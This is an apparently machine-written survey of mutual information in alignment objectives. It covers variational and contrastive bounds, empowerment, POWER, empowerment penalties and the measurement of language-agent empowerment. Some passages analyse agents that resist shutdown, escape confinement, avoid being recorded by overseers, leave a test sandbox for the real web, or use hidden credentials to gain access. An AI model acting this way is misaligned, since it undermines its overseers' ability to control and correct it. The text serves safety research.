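# Mutual Information in AI Alignment Objectives

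## Mutual information and how it becomes a training objective

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. It is zero when the two variables are independent and grows as each becomes more useful for predicting the other. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, use mutual information in training objectives, the numbers that training raises or lowers by adjusting the system. Some of these objectives reward an agent for keeping control over its future or for widening a person's options. Others reward a language model for responding differently under different written principles, or for giving answers that help predict another model's answers.

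Mutual information is appealing partly because it needs no labels marking which behaviour is good and applies to any pair of variables, whether they are pixels, button presses or paragraphs. This generality also causes most of the trouble, because mutual information depends on whether two variables are linked, not on whether anybody wanted the link. Claude Shannon developed it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to work out how fast telegraph and telephone lines could carry messages, and he set aside the meaning of the messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Alignment researchers can't ignore meaning as a telephone company could, so they have to add it back some other way.

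### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. For a variable A that takes the value a with probability p(a),

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, a fair choice among eight options has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. A yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "yes" is usually right. Much of the machine-learning literature uses natural logarithms instead, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

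Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the average uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. Mutual information is the difference that B makes:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) = H(B) − H(B|A).

The two forms are always equal, because each works out to H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B), where H(A,B) is the entropy of the pair. The first form shows how much B reduces uncertainty about A. The second shows that mutual information is high only when B varies a lot and A accounts for the variation. If B is the behaviour of an AI system, a system that always does the same thing therefore scores zero, however good that behaviour is.

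Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), measures how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A when C is already known. Work on language models nearly always needs it, with the user's prompt as C, because two variables that both depend on the prompt would otherwise seem related even when the prompt explains everything they share.

All these quantities depend on how often each input value occurs. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output over all input distributions. One of Shannon's examples is a channel with three symbols. The first always arrives intact, but in the worst case noise makes the other two indistinguishable to the receiver. A sender who uses all three equally often gets 0.92 bits per symbol through. A sender who uses the first symbol half the time gets 1 bit through, which is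 the maximum and therefore the capacity. Capacity describes what a sender could achieve, which may be more than any actual sender does. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for keeping many future states within reach, is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its future states.

### A witness and a yes-or-no fact

Suppose a fact is equally likely to be true or false, so a listener starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A witness answers a question about it with "yes" or "no".

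| Witness | Correct answers | Mutual information between fact and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 100% | 1 bit |
| Always says the opposite | 0% | 1 bit |
| Always says "yes" | 50% | 0 bits |
| Errs at random 10% of the time | 90% | 0.53 bits |

The honest witness leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The contrary witness also provides 1 bit, because a listener who knows the habit can flip the answer, and the definition assumes an observer who knows all the probabilities involved. The witness who always says "yes" is right half the time, but the answer never varies, so H(answer) and the mutual information are both 0. When the witness errs 10% of the time, the listener is 90% sure after each answer. That leaves −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

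A 10% error rate loses nearly half the information because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets 1% of them wrong. It delivers 919 bits a second, not the 990 left after subtracting the errors. He checked this reasoning with a line so noisy that the output is unrelated to the input. About half the symbols still come out right, but the line delivers no information, since flipping a coin at the receiving end would do equally well.

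The tie between the honest witness and the contrary one is an instance of a general rule, and a third way of writing mutual information makes the rule easy to prove:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log { p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) }.

Mutual information does not change when the values of B are renamed by any one-to-one rule f, a property called relabelling invariance. "B equals b" and "f(B) equals f(b)" are the same event, so they have the same probability, both alone and jointly with any value of A. Every term in the sum therefore keeps its value, and I(A; f(B)) = I(A;B). For example, the contrary witness is the honest witness with "yes" and "no" swapped, so the two give the same mutual information. The property also holds for continuous variables under smooth, invertible maps.

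The number of possible relabellings grows quickly with the number of values. Ten written principles and ten styles of response allow 3,628,800 one-to-one pairings. All of them have the same mutual information, but the designers intended only one. An objective made of mutual information alone has nothing that ties the values of a variable to their intended meanings. This tie, called the anchor, has to come from another term in the objective, examples in the data, or tendencies the model had before training.

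Knowing a third variable can completely change how much information one variable carries about another. Suppose a witness tosses a coin in private, tells the truth on heads and says the opposite on tails. The answers carry 0 bits about the fact for a listener who didn't see the coin, but the full 1 bit for one who did. A secret code with a key works the same way.

Information can also leak away between source and listener. Let a clerk write down the answers of the witness who errs 10% of the time, and let the clerk also err 10% of the time. The written record is wrong in 18% of cases and carries 0.32 bits about the fact, down from 0.53. The data-processing inequality generalises this. If C depends on A only through B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B), so nothing that anyone does to a signal can add information about its source. The proof splits the information that B and C jointly carry about A in two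 ways:

I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

The term I(A;C|B) is zero because C adds no information about A once B is known, and the last term cannot be negative. Invertible processing loses no information. However, the inequality does not account for how easily information can be used. Encrypting a document, for example, preserves all its information but makes it useless to a reader without the key.

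### A guesser in place of the true probabilities

Four probabilities fully describe the witness example, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write roughly 10^470 different 100-token responses, and the entropy of its responses is an average over all of them. It is easy to compute the probability of a given response to a given prompt, but infeasible to compute the response's overall probability, averaged over every goal, principle or line of reasoning that might have led to it. *The IM Algorithm* (Barber and Agakov, 2003) describes the same difficulty in general terms. The output's distribution is a mixture over all inputs, and its entropy has no tractable formula outside a few special cases.

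Their way round it is to settle for a lower bound. Start from I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B). The term −H(A|B) is the average of log p(A|B), the logarithm of the true probability of A given B. Nobody knows that probability, so put a guesser q(A|B) in its place, meaning any model that takes B as input and outputs probabilities for A. On average the true probabilities earn a higher logarithm than the guesser's. The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions that is never negative. Therefore

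I(A;B) ≥ H(A) + average of log q(A|B),

and the two sides are equal only when the guesser is exactly right. This is the variational bound, also known as the Barber–Agakov bound.

If the guesser is a juror who rates the 10%-error witness as 90% reliable, the bound equals the true mutual information of 0.53 bits. If the juror rates the same witness as 99.9% reliable, the bound falls almost to zero, because a logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The bound can also distinguish the honest witness from the contrary one, but only if the juror's assumptions are fixed. When the juror always assumes 90% reliability, the honest witness scores 0.85 bits and the contrary one scores −2.3. When the juror learns from experience, both witnesses end up at 1 bit. A frozen guesser can therefore favor honest reports over contrary ones, and training the guesser along with the system removes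 that preference.

Barber and Agakov train both the guesser and the system that produces B. They hold the guesser fixed while adjusting the system, then hold the system fixed while refitting the guesser, and repeat. Training doesn't require estimating H(A). If designers draw A themselves, say as one of eight equally likely labels, H(A) is 3 bits. If A comes from data, H(A) is an unknown constant, so it doesn't affect how training should adjust the system or the guesser.

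Objectives that aim to lower mutual information need an upper bound, because a lower bound can fall while the true value stays the same. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes the matching upper bound, which also goes back to Barber and Agakov. It replaces the overall distribution of B with an approximation q(B) and measures how far p(B|A) differs from q(B) on average. Computing the bound requires knowing p(B|A), which is usually possible when B is an internal representation that the designers compute themselves.

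### InfoNCE, or the multiple-choice version

A guesser that assigns a probability to every possible value of A is hard to build when A is itself an image or a paragraph. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, replaced the open question with a multiple-choice one. Take one value b and a list of K candidates for A. One candidate came with b, and the other K − 1 came from unrelated pairs. A scoring function gives each candidate a positive score for how well it fits b, and the estimate, InfoNCE, is

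average of log { score of the true candidate / mean score of all K candidates }.

On average, InfoNCE never exceeds the mutual information. To prove this, let Z be the position of the true candidate in the list, with all K positions equally likely. The true candidate's share of the total score is a guesser's probability for Z. InfoNCE is then the variational bound applied to Z, which is log K plus the average log-probability of the correct position. So it cannot exceed the information that b and the list together carry about Z. The list alone carries no information about Z, so all of this information comes from adding b, and it is at most I(Z, list; b). Once Z is known, b depends on the list only through the true candidate, so I(Z, list; b) equals I(A;B). The original derivation by van den Oord and colleagues used an approximation, and Poole and colleagues gave the first proof without it.

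By the same reasoning, InfoNCE cannot exceed log K, however strongly A and B depend on each other, because the position Z has only log K bits of entropy. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) derives the same limit algebraically. The true candidate's score is one of the terms in the total, so its share is below 1 and the logarithm of that share is negative, which means the estimate can be at most log K. Sixteen samples give at most 4 bits and 128 give at most 7, and raising the limit by one bit requires doubling the number of samples.

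Language models don't need a separately learned scoring function, because the likelihood p(b|a) is itself an optimal score. Let b be a response and a the written principle in the prompt. Suppose the response has probability 0.02 under its own principle and 0.001 under each of fifteen others. (Real responses are far less probable, but only the ratios matter.) The mean of all sixteen probabilities is about 0.0022, and the term is 3.2 bits. If the other fifteen probabilities fall to zero, the term reaches its maximum of 4 bits, and making the response still more distinctive can't raise it. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, use this form to train models to follow written principles.

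InfoNCE underestimates mutual information even when the true value is under the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) derived a tighter limit in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. If the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates, although log 4 is 2, and at most 1.93 with 64. For a true value of 4 bits and sixteen candidates, their formula gives a maximum of 3.05. They argue that InfoNCE should not count as an estimator of mutual information, because it measures success at the multiple-choice game. Their fix in effect adds a "none of these" option, which determines the scale of the scores and removes most of the error.

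### How far samples can go

Poole and colleagues compared InfoNCE with several other estimators, including some without its ceiling, on artificial data whose true mutual information they knew. With batches of 64 pairs, InfoNCE gave steady estimates that levelled off at the logarithm of the batch size, while the methods without that ceiling gave estimates that fluctuated. Combining the two kinds reduced one problem but worsened the other, and no method was both accurate and steady when the mutual information was large and the batch small.

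McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on any method that uses N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information. If the method's bounds hold with 99% confidence whatever the underlying distribution, then with high probability the bound it gives is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. A million samples can therefore certify at most about 33 nats, or 47 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. They also found an error in the proof that MINE, a popular neural estimator, is accurate with far fewer samples.

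Their argument is a version of the birthday problem. Suppose we draw N samples from a variable whose values hardly ever repeat. Repeats would be rare if the variable had a few dozen times N² equally likely values, or any larger number, and we could not tell these cases apart from the samples. A safe lower bound on the entropy therefore cannot exceed the entropy in the smallest case, which is about 2 ln N plus a constant. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy and has the same limit. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) contains a closely related theorem. Both results imply that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information to be certified.

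The result does not rule out methods that assume something about the distribution or give up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating H(A) and H(A|B) separately, each with its own predictive model, and subtracting. The estimate can be too high or too low, but in their tests it tracked large values better than the lower bounds did. For many alignment objectives, the limit matters little. If A is one of eight labels, the mutual information is at most 3 bits. The limit becomes a problem when both variables have high entropy, as with long texts or images.

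It is also unclear whether the accuracy of the estimate matters to training. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, passed each half through its own encoder (a network that turns an image into a list of numbers), and trained the encoders to raise the estimated mutual information between the two outputs. In one experiment the encoders were invertible by construction. Invertible relabelling doesn't change mutual information, so its true value was the same for every setting of the weights. Yet the estimate rose during training, and a simple classifier became better at identifying digits from the top half's encoding. They then trained an encoder of the same design to make the digits as hard as possible for the classifier to identify. The classifier's accuracy was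 lower than the 85% it reached on raw pixels, although the true mutual information was the same.

Two further results support the same conclusion. Scoring functions that gave tighter bounds could produce less useful encodings than simple ones that gave loose bounds. When different networks were trained to the same estimated value, the choice of network affected the quality of the encoding more than the choice of estimator did. Six years later, Ryu and colleagues found that their more accurate estimator didn't improve performance on practical tasks either. This evidence comes from images and may not apply in detail to agents or language models. Still, it is a good reason to be careful about crediting the objective when a system trained on "mutual information" turns out well. The cause may be the scoring function, the network or its starting weights.

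### Three choices behind every objective

A designer can choose which two variables to couple, and the choice determines what kind of behaviour is rewarded. Empowerment uses the mutual information between actions and future states. Mutual information between principles and responses rewards following instructions, and mutual information between two reports on the same question rewards reports that help predict each other. The formula barely changes, so arguments about whether such an objective is safe are mostly about which variables are chosen.

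One of the two variables is often latent, a hidden label such as a skill number or a person's goal that behaviour is meant to reflect. An agent that draws its own skill numbers loses nothing if skills 3 and 5 are swapped, because the numbers are arbitrary. A person's goals are not arbitrary, so it matters a great deal which outcome each one leads to. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an interface rewired so that every goal a user might pursue leads to the wrong outcome, yet the mutual information between goals and outcomes does not drop. The user is in the same position as the contrary witness's listener, except that the user may have no way to flip the answer.

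The last choice is whether to raise or lower the mutual information. Most of the objectives above raise it. An information bottleneck does both. It is an internal representation that should keep what predicts some target and discard the rest of the input, so training raises the information between representation and target and lowers the information between representation and input. The lowering term penalizes every bit equally, so whether a fact about the input survives depends on how much it helps predict the target. Training therefore favors keeping a misleading clue if it predicts the target well.

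## Empowerment as a reward for the agent itself

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new reward for every task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for one that would suit any agent in any environment. They started from things that animals and people pursue almost regardless of their other goals. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and an Othello player with more legal moves tends to do better. Their companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), adds the example of a bacterium surrounded by sugar, which lives longer and so can reach more places. They argued that all of these advantages give the agent more options. They suspected that evolution had given organisms a general drive towards options, because death alone gives a small population too little feedback about which situations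 to avoid.

Counting an agent's available actions does not measure its options, since many actions may have the same effect. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no control over anything. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent puts a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, into the channel, and what comes out is the reading S of its own sensors n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

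empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S).

Only effects that the agent can perceive count toward its empowerment. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, that control adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's later paper *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) describes empowerment as the options "available and visible" to an organism. Later work often replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world, which amounts to assuming that the agent perceives the full state of the world.

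### Counting reachable states

The formula simplifies when every action has exactly one outcome. The mutual information is H(S) − H(S|A), and knowing the actions settles the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) is left to maximise. Entropy is highest when all possible outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can achieve this by choosing one action sequence for each outcome and picking among them at random. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early work, derives this result.

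Klyubin and colleagues used a grid where the agent can step in four directions or stay put. In an open cell, the agent can reach five positions in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corridor it can reach three positions, which gives 1.58 bits. A dead end allows two positions and 1 bit, and a sealed cell allows one position and 0 bits. Over two steps in the open, the 25 possible action sequences lead to only 13 different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. Over five steps it is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits.

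Placing a box on the grid can change these values without anyone programming the effect. If the box is fixed, it blocks some paths, and five-step empowerment near it drops to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells instead of 61. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment next to the box rises to 7.79 bits, because the final state now includes the box's position as well as the agent's. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the box doesn't change empowerment.

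When actions have uncertain outcomes, counting no longer works, and the standard way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all actions equally likely and calculates how far each action's outcomes differ from the average outcomes over all actions. It then raises the probability of actions with distinctive outcomes, lowers the rest, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing. The amount of computation grows with the number of action sequences, and five moves over ten steps already give 9.8 million sequences.

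### What an agent could do and what it does

Capacity assumes that the agent can choose any distribution over actions, so empowerment depends on the agent's situation and not on how it behaves there. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and future states under the behaviour the agent actually follows. It can be lower than empowerment, just as Shannon's sender fell short of capacity by using all three symbols equally often. Effective empowerment is 0 for an agent that always takes the same action.

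The last case matters for safety. An agent that has the keys to every room in a building but always walks to the same one has large empowerment but zero effective empowerment. Low effective empowerment can therefore mean that the agent has no control, or that it has plenty and uses it in one fixed way.

Effective empowerment is the easier of the two to turn into a reward. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a version built on the variational bound. A second model, the guesser q, sees the state s before an action and the state s′ after it, and guesses which action a came between them. The agent's reward is log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s), where π is the agent's own probability of taking that action. In an open cell, an agent that moves at random and a guesser that is always right earn 0 − log₂(1/5) = 2.32 bits per step. In a sealed cell the guesser can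 do no better than one in five, and the reward is 0. On average,

reward ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment.

The left-hand gap is zero when the guesser is exactly right, and the right-hand gap is zero when the agent's behaviour attains the capacity. Training on this reward encourages the agent to take varied actions with predictable effects and to move to places where such actions are possible. The reward must be conditioned on the current state. Belikov points out that otherwise an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another would score well on the information between state and action, despite having almost no choice about where it ends up.

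### Survival, keys and the length of the horizon

An agent that seeks high-empowerment states will avoid dying even if nobody instructs it to. Klyubin and colleagues note that once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero from then on. The same reasoning applies to being switched off, since a switched-off machine has no actions that change what happens to it. It also applies to confinement. An agent in a locked room gains empowerment by picking up the key, because the key gives it access to the rest of the building. In simulations reviewed by Salge and colleagues, agents that maximise empowerment balance poles and move to the central parts of mazes, although nobody had rewarded either behaviour.

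How strongly these tendencies appear depends on the horizon n. With a one-step horizon, an agent in the middle of a tiny locked room has the same empowerment, 2.32 bits, as an agent in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps in a maze of 100 cells, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and gives the agent no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything sees no difference between situations. This effect could limit the accumulation of control only when the world is small compared with what the agent can do.

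The agent also has no reason to use its options for anything except getting more of them. Salge and colleagues stress that such an agent only calculates how it *could* affect the world. It won't go to a state with few options, even if its builders want it there. The options also needn't be useful. In Klyubin and colleagues' example, a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash visible to its own eyes would keep both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash helps it do anything, because together they carry information.

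Nothing in the formula refers to anyone else's options. Salge and colleagues summarise simulations by Capdepuy in which several agents share a world and each raises its own empowerment. Sometimes all of them end up with a lot, and sometimes one agent can gain only at another's expense. (Rewarding an agent for a *person's* empowerment is a different objective, with troubles of its own.)

### POWER, or the ability to achieve many goals

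Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define control through goals instead of information. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. The optimal value V*(s) is the total reward that the best possible behaviour collects starting from state s, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Their measure, POWER, averages this over many reward functions:

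POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control, and the factor in front converts a long-run total into a per-step amount.

For comparison, suppose the agent chooses one of k places and then stays there permanently. Each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The highest of k such numbers averages k/(k + 1), which is the POWER of the starting state.

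| Places to choose from | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 0.99 |

The two measures rank these situations identically but grow very differently. Going from 100 places to 200 adds a whole bit of empowerment, as much as going from one place to two, but adds only 0.005 to POWER. An agent that wants options for the sake of some goal therefore gains little from a second hundred, while an agent rewarded for the options themselves gains another bit every time they double.

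The difference in role between empowerment and POWER matters more than the difference in formula. Empowerment serves as the agent's own reward, while Turner and colleagues use POWER to study agents with other rewards. They prove that in many environments most reward functions make power-seeking optimal. The proof relies on symmetry. If one branch of the environment contains a copy of the other branch and something more, then entering the larger branch is optimal for at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown typically leads to a single state and staying on leads to many, so most reward functions favor staying on. The theorems cover optimal behavior in finite environments that the agent fully observes, and Turner and colleagues state that they do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

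Even within those limits, the action that gives an agent the most POWER may not be the best one for its goal. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads towards three possible end states and another leads more directly to two of the three. The first action has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour unless the third end state is the best one. An agent rewarded for its options would always choose the first action.

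### Where the two measures disagree

Empowerment measures an agent's influence at a single moment n steps ahead, and Turner and colleagues constructed cases where this gives strange results. In one, empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd, so it doesn't converge as n grows. The same happens in a hallway with two rooms if the agent starts in the hallway and has to move at every step. After one step it can be in either room, which is 1 bit. After two steps it must be back in the hallway, which is 0 bits, and the values keep alternating. POWER adds up rewards over the whole future and does converge.

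Their other case concerns commitment. Suppose an agent passes through one of several black states and later reaches one of several red states. In the first environment, its choice of black state restricts which red states it can reach, while in the second it can choose any red state. At every moment the number of reachable states is the same in both environments, so empowerment is the same at every horizon. But if the leftmost black state and the rightmost red state each carry a reward, only an agent in the second environment can collect both. POWER is higher in the second environment, which seems right.

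Turner and colleagues concede that measuring the information between actions and whole trajectories could fix empowerment here. With two black and two red states, empowerment would then be 1 bit in the restricted environment, which allows two paths, and 2 bits in the free one, which allows four.

Both measures also overstate what an agent can do when it doesn't know which actions would work. Some sequence of actions would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket, so POWER counts winning as something you can do. Empowerment does the same if the win is among the outcomes it counts, because capacity also assumes the best use of every action. Turner and colleagues propose replacing optimal behaviour with the best behaviour the agent knows about for each goal. This makes the measure more realistic, but it then depends on what the agent has learned, which an outsider may not know.

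### The argument that universal AI maximises empowerment

Turner and colleagues describe agents that seek power as a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the most capable agents would also seek it directly. They study AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a perfectly rational agent, which considers every computable environment, weights each by its fit to experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI. Self-AIXI, a more learnable variant, predicts its own future actions from a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, instead of planning over all possibilities. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI that penalises the mismatch between ζ and the optimal policy π*.

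They then write down the variational bound on empowerment, with ζ in the role of the guesser, and arrive at

variational empowerment = empowerment − mismatch between π* and ζ.

As Self-AIXI learns, its behaviour approaches AIXI's and the mismatch goes to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi take this to mean that variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and conclude that AIXI "emerges as an agent that maximizes empowerment". Learning itself would then lead the agent to seek power, even where doing so brings no extra reward.

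The conclusion doesn't follow, because reducing the mismatch to zero makes variational empowerment equal to empowerment without necessarily increasing empowerment itself. Their equation maximizes over guessers, not over the situations the agent could steer itself into. The best guesser raises the bound to the true mutual information but leaves that information unchanged. Their argument closes only the left-hand gap in Belikov's chain of inequalities, and even closing both gaps wouldn't determine which states the agent visits.

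One counterexample has an agent in an open hall next to a cell with a one-way door. The agent gets a reward at every step in the cell and none in the hall. Early on, it wanders the hall with 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment, and if its self-prediction is off by 1 bit, its variational empowerment is 1.32 bits. Later it learns the optimal policy, which is to enter the cell and stay. Its self-prediction error is then 0, which makes variational empowerment a tight bound, but empowerment itself has also fallen to 0.

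The derivation also has an earlier problem. Hayashi and Takahashi use the agent's history as the future state, and they define a history as the record of observations, actions and rewards. Because this record includes the actions, the mutual information between actions and history is just the entropy of the actions, and its maximum is the same in a sealed cell as in an open field. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that senses all its past actions as another way to get a flat empowerment landscape. Hayashi and Takahashi also define the optimal policy as picking the single best action. If there are no ties, its actions have no entropy, so the mutual information under that policy is zero.

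Hayashi and Takahashi also offer a more intuitive argument. If two regions give the same reward for now, an agent with an empowerment bonus prefers the one with more possible actions. This holds only if someone has added the bonus. AIXI might well choose the same region without it, because that region may yield more reward later, which is the instrumental reason Turner and colleagues had already given. The paper has no experiments, and it assumes unlimited computation and that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. There may be a good case that very capable agents would seek power, but this derivation doesn't add to it.

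### Penalising empowerment instead

If rewarding empowerment makes an agent gather control, penalizing empowerment might limit how much control it gathers. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) considered this as a way to prevent side effects, the damage an agent does because its reward leaves out most of what people care about. They wanted a cleaning robot to avoid positions where it could easily do harm. For example, it shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. An empowerment penalty seems to discourage this, since the bucket gives the robot more options.

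*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested penalizing an agent's empowerment, but noted that the idea "as written would not quite work". Suppose the agent can press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. It has two actions, so the button gives it at most 1 bit of empowerment, the same as the switch on a desk lamp. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so relabelling "lamp off" as "a million houses dark" doesn't change it. The penalty therefore limits how finely an agent can control the world without accounting for how much is at stake in each choice.

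The opposite error occurs if somebody stands nearby writing down everything the agent does. Now every action sequence leaves a different trace in the world, and empowerment is at its maximum although hardly anything has happened. For the agent on the open grid, five steps allow 3,125 sequences. A complete written record would raise its empowerment from 5.93 bits to 11.6. A penalised agent would therefore have a reason to avoid being recorded, which is about the last thing its overseers should want. (An agent rewarded for empowerment would have a reason to keep a diary.)

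The penalty can even cause the damage it was supposed to prevent. The agent could break an intact vase later, so breaking it now removes an option and lowers the agent's empowerment.

Later researchers looked for versions of the idea without these defects. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, mentions penalising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna and colleagues wrote that maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible damage but encourage the agent to interfere with what others are doing. They added that penalising only a drop in empowerment, compared with a baseline, would miss some side effects.

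*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) also replaces bits with goals. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises it for becoming more or less able to achieve them. The agent is now penalised for breaking the vase if any auxiliary goal involves the vase. Unlike bits, the auxiliary goals provide a scale on which some changes are larger than others. The method worked in small grid worlds, even with randomly generated goals, and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

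### Measuring the empowerment of language model agents

Counting states is impractical for an agent that browses the web, where the same page can appear in endless wordings. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method that estimates effective empowerment from transcripts of what such agents did. The future state is an observation a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. A language model turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers, and EELMA trains two InfoNCE scorers on these lists. One scores how well a future observation fits the current observation, and the other how well it fits the current observation and action together. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action adds about the future observation.

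With batches of 256, InfoNCE cannot exceed 8 bits, but nearly all the reported values are below 1, so this limit is not a problem. A more serious weakness is that the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge a remaining bias that disappears only with perfect training and unlimited comparisons.

On text versions of a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with values computed by counting. When another model rephrased every observation, counting became less accurate because it treated each new wording as a new state. Its typical error on the grid was 0.30 bits, against 0.05 for EELMA. The Hanoi results are harder to interpret. One comparison gives EELMA a typical error of 0.13 bits on rephrased text, but another gives it an average estimate of 0.025 bits where the true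 average is 0.295.

In these games, effective empowerment depended on the agent as well as the world. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving agents their last three responses as memory raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles got bigger, effective empowerment fell further below capacity, and the agents' scores fell too.

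Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a proxy for general capability that needs no hand-written tasks. They support this with a theorem adapted from work on assistants. If rewards are spread evenly over states, every state is reachable, and the agent chooses better actions with higher probability, then average reward is at least a constant times the square root of effective empowerment. A high value therefore guarantees a good average reward, but a low value doesn't guarantee either a good or a bad one, as with the agent that always walks to the same room.

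The experiments on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all well behind today's models. Estimated empowerment tracked reward closely on three of the four sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but not at all on the shopping site, where the main difficulty was reasoning about prices. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited did worse. The reward in these comparisons shrinks with every extra step, and the estimates can rank models differently from plain success rate. On the Reddit copy, o3 had the highest success rate, 17% against GPT-4o's 14%, but its estimated empowerment was 0.39 bits against GPT-4o's 0.71.

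Some high estimates came from unwanted behaviour. Qwen did badly on the Reddit tasks but had an estimate comparable to those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In about 40% of its attempts it had left the test environment for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, and the variety of pages it found there raised the estimate. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that use software tools, the estimates for three Qwen models rose with model size on airline tasks, as expected, at 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits. On the retail tasks, which all three nearly always failed, the order was reversed because the smaller models invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages back. The mutual information was real, since their actions did determine the responses, but it didn't help with the task.

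In the experiment closest to a safety application, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site. To do its task, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o with one step of memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts, while GPT-4o-mini never did. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such jumps to detect an agent gaining access, without a predefined list of forbidden actions.

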